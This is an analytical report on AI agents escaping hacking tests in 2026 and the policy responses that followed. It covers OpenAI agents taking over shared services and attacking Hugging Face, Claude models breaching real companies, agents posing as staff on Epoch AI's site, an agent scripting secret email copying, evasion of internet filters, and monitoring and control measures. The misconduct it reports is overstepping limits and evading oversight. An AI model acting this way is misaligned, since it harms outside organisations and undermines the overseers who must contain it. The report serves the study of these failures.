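OpenAI had earlier chances to notice, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out:

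- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents in training using an earlier message board and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had crashed the shared service, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, and hacking tests resumed two days later.

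The leaders responsible for incident response did not realize at the time that agents were communicating with one another. As with *Challenger*'s O-rings, the warning did not reach the people who could have acted on it. The decisions that mattered were to give the agents access to a shared service and to let the test continue on 27 June, neither of which was about release.

OpenAI has since extended the monitoring of its models' reasoning. It estimates that the new monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, though attacks are much easier to catch in hindsight. Staff also had an alert on 27 June and let the test run. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, which addresses that problem more directly.

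Stopping the models also took more than a week. OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 20 July and reported three days later that it had stopped all work using that family of models, but it found another version still running on 29 July.

By then, agents had also taken administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research computing. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its infrastructure. OpenAI describes a narrower incident and says it did not affect customer data or its products.

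The test set-up and the models' behaviour were both at fault. Better isolation would have contained the agents, but over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway to help the group. OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training, where agents had sometimes earned rewards for getting around broken tasks. In at least one training run, agents tried to probe the surrounding systems more often as training went on.

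Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, but OpenAI set the scope of their investigation and could redact non-public information. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. The model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation, including of how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

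### Other agents that left their tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The earliest break-in happened in April, so Anthropic took about three months to discover it. The two victims Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins.

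Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. In fact they had access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. The three models reacted differently when they came across real systems:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it never stopped for that reason.
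- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Its reasoning had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks said 2026.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it concluded that the target was real, it stopped.

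Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is a fair description of the third model, but much less fair of Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that the victim was real. Anthropic also cautiously suggests that newer models may behave better, but the evidence for a trend is thin because it comes from only three models, each in a different scenario.

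Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, had a case in which agents left a test environment and reached an outside organisation's systems. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five such cases in the three companies' disclosures about July and August.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent escaped again. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that the agent, during a training run, bypassed a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused other work. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

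| Incident | Had the company released the model? | Fault in the set-up | Fault in the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No for about 95% of the agents | Weak isolation, impossible tasks | Knowingly went outside the task |
| Anthropic, company database | Yes, Opus 4.7 | Internet left open | Continued after recognising a real target |
| Anthropic, malicious package | To selected partners, Mythos 5 | Internet left open | Talked itself out of a correct suspicion |
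| Anthropic, 9,000 targets | No | Internet left open | Stopped, but late |
| OpenAI, 20 September | No, still in training | Filter let it through | Got around a restriction |

The table gives each model's status when the company disclosed the case. Anthropic may have run some of its tests before it released the model.

### How common escapes are

Most of these cases are public because the company responsible chose to disclose them. In late September, Michael Parekh's newsletter quoted an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, and that the problem was "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known". An episode could be anything from a break-in to an agent looking somewhere it shouldn't, so the figure is weak evidence about harm. But with so many episodes under investigation, five published cases are probably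 a poor guide to how often agents misbehave.

There is no overall count of the tests in which nothing went wrong, only two partial counts, and neither can be taken to represent the industry. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found break-ins in six, or about one in 23,500. The UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, according to Cross. The second rate is nearly 2,000 times the first, but an unauthorised action need not be a break-in, and the two sets of tests presumably gave agents very different opportunities.

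Huang advises more testing and expects evaluation to grow tenfold. If that meant ten times as many runs, Anthropic's rate would produce about 60 break-ins instead of six. Companies would have to cut the rate of break-ins per run by 90% to keep the total from rising. Testing is still worth doing, since a company that skipped it would release models without knowing what they could do. But hacking tests are themselves dangerous and need their own protections.

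The tests may also exaggerate how dangerous the same models are when customers use them, because the companies had switched off many of their safeguards. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that its customers' agents use, and the tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100. If the number of attackers had fallen by the same factor, fewer than seven of the 700 would have been left. Those few might still have been enough to break into Hugging Face's servers, since a single agent found the first way in and the others copied it.

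### Two readings of the same failures

Huang sees the Hugging Face attack as poor engineering that better isolation can fix, and thinks a laboratory that can't contain its experiments should shut. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, an employee of the security company Forescout takes a similar view of the causes, arguing that instructions to a model can't make up for weak infrastructure around it. Anthropic's three cases support this view best. Its models used basic techniques and got out through a connection that nobody had checked, so testing it beforehand would have prevented all three.

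Amodei argues that capabilities are advancing faster than safeguards, and he would expect similar failures at several companies in one summer. Carelessness alone doesn't explain them well. If a laboratory had made the same mistake with an internet connection in 2023, its models could hardly have used the connection to break into a company. As models improve, a given standard of isolation becomes less adequate even if nobody gets more careless.

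The two readings differ more clearly on what to expect after a repair. If Huang is right, a proper repair should last, and new escapes should come through weaknesses that nobody has repaired yet. If Amodei is right, stronger models should keep finding new ways out, and companies should keep discovering these after models have used them.

After its first repair, OpenAI brought the rebuilt service online early on 6 July with the known weaknesses blocked, but agents reached the internet by another route less than two days later. The much larger repair after 20 July lasted about two months before the September escape. Amodei could point out that both repairs failed, while Huang could point out that the second lasted far longer and that the September escape seems to have done much less harm. Two repairs are too few to establish a trend, especially as the agents and tasks had changed.

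Both repairs also left some outside connection. After July, OpenAI cut off most internet access for its research but kept a controlled service for work that needed web pages. None of the cases above involved an agent escaping from a machine with no network connection. Full isolation may therefore work, but only for companies that don't need to train agents on the live internet.

### Incidents since October

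On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. To study how agents respond to impossible tasks, the research company Trajectory Labs had asked them for the answers to problems that did not exist and told them never to give up. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, the agents looked for administrators' credentials and posed as staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed the switch and returned to the real one.

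Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. If so, the model had been on general sale for a week. The set-up was plainly at fault, since the agents had internet access and orders not to stop, but nobody had told them to attack a website. The case partly fits Huang's prediction, because it happened at a company that had not isolated its agents. But it also shows a limit to his remedy, because anyone who buys access to the model can run a badly contained test, however well Google contains its own.

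OpenAI disclosed another incident on 18 November, a few weeks after it happened. After a reset of its working memory, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them, and no email was sent. Hindustan Times did not specify whether the model was already on sale. The cause seems to be the model's behaviour, which better isolation would not have fixed. OpenAI thinks the behaviour may have come from training meant to protect the model against malicious instructions hidden in what it reads. If so, an attempt to fix one safety problem created another.

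## Pauses, company commitments and the proposal to slow together

OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused or postponed work, though no law required it. OpenAI twice stopped part of its development work within ten weeks of tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Anthropic suspended some work over the summer and announced in November that it had postponed training its next model.

| Company and period | What stopped | How long |
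|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Hacking tests with outside partners, riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

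During pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for doing tasks well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the dates of the August pauses, and Holland & Knight, an American law firm, adds that OpenAI slowed its development more broadly after July. Anthropic described its summer pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted at the end of August.

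OpenAI's September pause was broader. It followed the escape of 20 September and lasted until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their sandboxes, and they found flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and barred internet access before training resumed, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

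Eleven days was evidently long enough to find real faults. It is less clear that the repairs are good enough, because OpenAI both made and tested them. In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, and they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for those either.

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its latest model from November to January, or later if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. The delay did not follow a particular incident. Amodei said the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is moving technical staff to safety work and building computing systems that better protect its models against theft.

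OpenAI did roughly what Huang recommends, which is to pause when a company loses control of development. Anthropic's delay is closer to pacing, since the company slowed down before anything had gone wrong with the new model.

### Why a costly pause may be hard to see

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. Readers probably won't find one in public data either.

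Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best model's score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, losing 11 days of progress would lower the score by 0.4 points. Epoch's score for an older model, OpenAI's o1, differs by the same amount between two editions of its tables. Even a six-week delay would lower the best score by only 1.6 points, and the difference would show up months later, when the delayed model came out.

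Revenue is no better a guide. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion at the end of September, up from a run rate of over $40 billion reported in August. That revenue came from models OpenAI had already trained, which customers could keep using while training was paused. If the next model would add $20 billion a year, releasing it 11 days late would lose OpenAI about $0.6 billion, less than 1% of annual revenue. The loss could be much larger if a rival won customers in the meantime, but nobody can observe how fast revenue would have grown without the pause.

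The record also includes only the pauses that companies were willing to make. If companies stop for 11 days because stopping for six months would ruin them, the short pauses will look affordable but provide no evidence about longer ones.

Anthropic's share price is weak evidence that investors don't mind delay. The shares rose 15.9% on the Monday that Amodei announced the postponement, but Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* says he published the essay that night, in which case trading had already finished. The company had also been on the stock market for only 11 days, and its valuation had fallen from $2 trillion to around $1.3 trillion in that time, so large movements were normal.

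A few weeks before the announcement, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the company stopped all development for six weeks a year, it would lose 12% of its annual progress but still improve its models about 1.8 times as fast as it did a year earlier. It would have to stop for 26 weeks a year to return to that earlier pace. Postponing only pretraining has a smaller effect than stopping all development, since other work continues.

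Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. If it produced a stronger model every nine weeks, as it did with Mythos in the spring, and could not start on the next until the wait ended, each cycle would take 11 weeks and progress would slow by 18%. The wait would slow progress much less if researchers could keep working with the previous model.

### How long company promises last

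In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. The company promised to define its fourth safety level by the time any model reached the third. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections because the model might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the policy by then contained general thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had promised.

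Anthropic's spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Because the company had already changed the policy, it had not broken the version then in force. It had published a marked-up document discussing the change, but did not list the removal of the promise in its main version history.

A larger change followed in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this condition may rarely be met. Yet nine months later Anthropic postponed pretraining, though its policy presumably did not require it to. The written policy is therefore a poor guide to the company's conduct, since Anthropic has done less than it originally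 promised but more than its revised policy required.

OpenAI put a similar condition into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI is at least candid here about the pressure from rivals that the economic models describe. The condition also means that the least careful company can influence how careful the others are.

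Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the Biden administration. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. On protecting model weights (the parameters that a thief would need to copy a model), the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, so some of those 11 may have had good security that they didn't disclose. But a promise that outsiders can't check is of little use to a rival deciding whether to slow down, even if the company keeps it.

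Amodei thinks competition can also strengthen promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes this mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want the job. Altman's response to Amodei's September essay is better evidence, since he promptly promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. However, copying an announcement is easy, and the arrangements that followed differed a good deal.

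### The letter from laboratory employees

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which came before Amodei's essay of that name, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the letter warned that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

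More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies had signed by the time of that report. They included Amodei and four other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The number of senior signatories suggests that the concern extends beyond the fringe of the industry.

The signatories' comments show much less agreement about what to do. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would like the laboratories to design the tools voluntarily before the government steps in. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not become excessive.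 The letter is good evidence that the signatories want the option of slowing down, but not that all 1,200 support slowing down now.

The chief executives' support for Amodei hides a similar disagreement. Amodei was asking for slower development. Elon Musk endorsed his essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Musk as saying that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

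### Embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan. Each company would give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. He thought the steps need not happen strictly in that order.

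Evaluators come first because the other steps depend on their checks, and evaluators working inside a company can see training runs that outsiders cannot. Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors work inside the largest banks.

Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access in October. OpenAI had tested a more limited version with METR and Redwood Research over the summer, separately from their six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The table's sources are CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* for Anthropic and CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* for OpenAI.

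| | OpenAI's pilot | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 21 July to 11 August | Announced 15 October, continuing |
| Outside staff | Two | Six |
| Access | Code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | Office space, company computers, and systems roughly as open as for Anthropic's own risk teams |
| Publication | A broad summary of a 61-page report | METR's own findings, which Anthropic can't veto |
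| Redactions | OpenAI could redact, and evaluators couldn't disclose that it had | Only in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute them |

METR's terms at Anthropic are much closer to what an independent auditor needs. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic sets for evaluators: expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access and freedom to publish. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations at OpenAI too.

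Anthropic still chooses who evaluates it, an arrangement Anderson distrusted in computer security. It also withholds customer data, legal advice and model architecture (the design of the network) from evaluators. Withholding the architecture could matter for pacing, because if a new design doubles the capability a company gets from the same chips, an evaluator who sees only the chips and the training schedule might conclude that progress had not sped up. thezvi argues that neither company has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect.

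Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of practice, and that six researchers will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. They would struggle to audit everything, but they could more easily confirm one large fact, such as whether a pretraining run costing hundreds of millions of dollars has started. METR used internal data and staff interviews to estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, so evaluators can evidently learn things about pace that outsiders could not.

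CNA reports that AI companies promote outside evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing it down. Huang, who supports auditors, could agree with that. Amodei wants the same evaluators in order to make a slowdown possible, so a company can welcome them without accepting the rest of his plan.

### Coordination and antitrust law

Coordination among companies in democratic countries, a step in Amodei's proposal, could conflict with American competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, including bare agreements to restrict output, as illegal "per se", whatever their justification. Courts judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

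The legal risk therefore depends largely on how the companies write an agreement. Promising to slow capability development together looks like restricting output. Investing jointly in safety research, while each company sets its own timetable, looks much safer legally. But a slowdown requires the first kind of promise, which courts view least favorably. Holland & Knight finds that existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection.

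Companies that agreed to slow down for safety's sake could still violate antitrust law. In a 1978 Supreme Court case that Holland & Knight cites, a society of professional engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Court rejected the argument, holding in effect that safety was a matter for legislation and that private competitors could not protect it by agreeing not to compete.

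Four people who use AI products have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, over an alleged agreement to slow down. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* reports their claim that the deal will slow improvements to subscriptions they pay for. They will need to prove both that there was an agreement and that it injured them. Chief executives praising one another's proposals in public does not clearly amount to an agreement. METR's finding that Anthropic was developing models faster than a year earlier supports neither the plaintiffs' claim of injury nor Anthropic's claim to be pacing its development.

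Amodei acknowledged the problem and called for government mediation or exemptions from antitrust law. He also argued, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime because laws take time. Embedded evaluators avoid most of the difficulty because each company can admit them on its own.

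On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to embedded evaluation. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Under the Accord, companies that had not matched Anthropic's commitment at least promise outside auditing. The Accord also gives the public a list of things to ask about. But Gan's model suggests that audits like these don't slow a race. The president's approval also doesn't exempt a slowdown from the Sherman Act. In a 1940 case that Holland & Knight also cites, oil companies argued that government officials had approved of their scheme to support prices, but the Supreme Court held that such approval gave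 them no immunity.

### Would a slowdown protect the leading companies?

NPR quotes David Bellamy, a researcher at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models. He estimates that the institute's model is six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and says a freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, makes a similar objection to any slowdown that companies coordinate privately.

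This depends on what the companies limit. Suppose a leader's model scores 100 and a follower's scores 94, and each normally gains one point a month:

- If both freeze, the follower stays six points behind for as long as the freeze lasts.
- If both go at half speed, the gap is still six points, but the follower now needs 12 months to cover it instead of six.
- If nobody may exceed a ceiling of 103, the leader reaches it after three months and the follower after nine. They are then level.

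Bellamy's objection is strong against a freeze or a shared speed limit but weak against a fixed ceiling. It is moderately strong against a ceiling that companies may pass once they have certain safeguards, because the richest company will probably have them first.

Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would not require frontier developers to sacrifice "commercial advantage", which invites some suspicion. Smaller rivals would like them to lose some of that advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote the essay. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. In his November essay, Amodei replies that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he proposes legislation.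 He and Karpf seem closer to each other on that point than either is to Huang.

### Perplexity as a common limit

A ceiling needs a measure that several companies can use. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposes one based on how well a model predicts text. A model gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose that in a four-token passage, the tokens that actually came next had been given probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 100%. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over the passage:

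(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 0) / 4 = 0.69

Perplexity is *e*<sup>0.69</sup>, or about 2, so the model predicted the passage as well as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

OpenAI published its scores on internal code that it had kept out of training. The last column converts each score into the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token.

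| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Probability of right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began solving open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The differences look small, but Pachocki argues that new abilities have appeared as the score fell, and that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, too fast for alignment and monitoring to keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he proposed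 neither a figure for the limit nor a date.

Pachocki lists several weaknesses of the score. The most serious one for setting a limit is that the score doesn't account for what happens after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. During that time OpenAI taught its models to reason at length, and they became far more capable. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

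Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose one model divides a text into 250 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.8, while another divides it into 200 longer tokens and has a log-perplexity of 1.0. The totals are both 200, so the models predicted the whole text equally well, though the second seems worse. Dividing each total by the number of characters would fix this, but differences in training data would still affect the scores, since a model trained mostly on code will do better on a test made of code.

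HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* reports that Microsoft tested its own base model on OpenAI's dataset and got 0.819, close to the result for the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. If so, companies can share a test when they want to, but they would have less reason to cooperate once a limit applied. Companies are tempted to inflate their scores on ordinary benchmarks, whereas a company approaching a limit would want to score worse. It could do this by training on less of whatever the test contains, with little loss in what its customers care about. An embedded evaluator might notice, which is another reason for Amodei to want evaluators in place first.

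A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, was unsure that perplexity is the right measure but preferred it to a limit on computing alone, because companies keep learning to get more from the same chips. That seems fair, though perplexity would work better as one of several limits, and OpenAI proposes using it alongside other evaluations. Publishing perplexity also shows rivals how far ahead a company is, and in Armstrong's model that kind of information makes a race more dangerous.

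### China and the time available

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He argues that researchers can learn much more from today's models, so they would have something to study while capabilities rose more slowly.

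He also says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Together, the two estimates create a difficulty. If the lead is nine months and American companies go at half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed, the Chinese companies catch up after 18 months. By then the American companies have made nine months' worth of progress, so the slowdown has given them nine extra months, less than even one year.

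If Chinese companies also slowed to three-quarters of their present speed, they would need 36 months to catch up, and the slowdown would gain 18 months. Amodei wants to achieve something like this by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, preventing theft of models, and blocking unauthorised distillation. Chinese developers might slow down even without these measures if they rely on learning from American models. But nobody knows how much they would slow down, and the whole case for democracies slowing down without China depends on that.

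An agreement with China would remove the difficulty if each side could check that the other was keeping it. Amodei says any such agreement must either make undetected cheating impossible or be so limited that cheating would not be militarily decisive. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, went further, proposing a negotiated freeze on training and releasing new models until both governments can ensure that people stay in control. Measuring perplexity would not make verification much easier, because inspectors would need to run the other country's models and know they had seen the best ones.

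Neither the US nor the Chinese government has accepted the idea of slowing down. NPR quotes Trump saying of a slowdown that "the only one that is happy about it is China". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. That reaction is unsurprising because Amodei also supports export controls, which would gain time without China's cooperation but make that cooperation harder to get. The two governments did, however, agree in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It could help them respond to an escape like the one at Hugging Face, but it does not limit what either country develops.

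## Laws on safety and their measured effect on innovation

Governments can regulate developers in their own territory without an agreement with China, and several have begun to do so. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply.

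California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and a shorter reporting deadline, but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Neither law requires developers to pass an outside test before releasing a model. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two laws as transparency legislation that Anthropic helped to pass.

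### What Congress is considering

The main bipartisan bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It uses California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and counts later modifications of a model as well as the original training run, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill's requirements vary with the size of the developer and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). PolicyRisk reports that the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage.

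Much of the argument is about state laws. The original bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In November, Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. She may go ahead without Obernolte and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Obernolte hopes to pass the summer's bill before a Democratic majority takes over on 3 January (Vedomosti, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026).

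The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of an AI system, but only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. An operator that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill counts only incidents outside structured testing, in systems that companies offer to others. Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill probably wouldn't have covered that attack, which began inside a test and mostly involved an unreleased model.

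The president could also veto any of these bills. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes a Columbia University professor who expects the Trump administration to veto whatever Congress passes.

### Amodei's case for mandatory testing

Amodei asked for much less in 2023 and 2024. He thought nobody knew enough about the form AI's dangers would take, so a detailed law might produce pointless paperwork and miss the largest risks. He favoured making developers disclose their tests and incidents, then using that evidence to write stricter rules. In his June 2026 essay, he argued that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities showed the dangers had arrived.

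Amodei proposed regulating frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test each model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the first three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if any of these risks was unacceptable. Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four risks and protect it from political favouritism.

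He accepts that regulation can reduce a product's benefits and discourage innovation, and that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. In the same essay he asks for faster approval of new drugs, which typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, because he expects AI to produce more candidates than the current system can handle. He thinks testing before sale is worth the delay for frontier AI, but that regulators could safely do less of it for many drugs.

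By November, after the summer's escapes, he was asking for more. Amodei set out five principles:

1. Developers would assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed private organisations would test models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
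4. A significantly more capable model could not help to improve future models until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.
5. An agency would set capability thresholds and block any model that crossed one without the required safety and security.

The June proposal covered release, so it would have done little about agents that escape during tests. The November version covers training and internal use, where those escapes happened.

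The waiting period could slow development substantially. For a company that produces a stronger model every nine weeks, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would slow development by at most 18%, but a 60-day wait could slow it by up to 49% and a 90-day wait by up to 59%. Amodei would probably allow exceptions for safety and security work.

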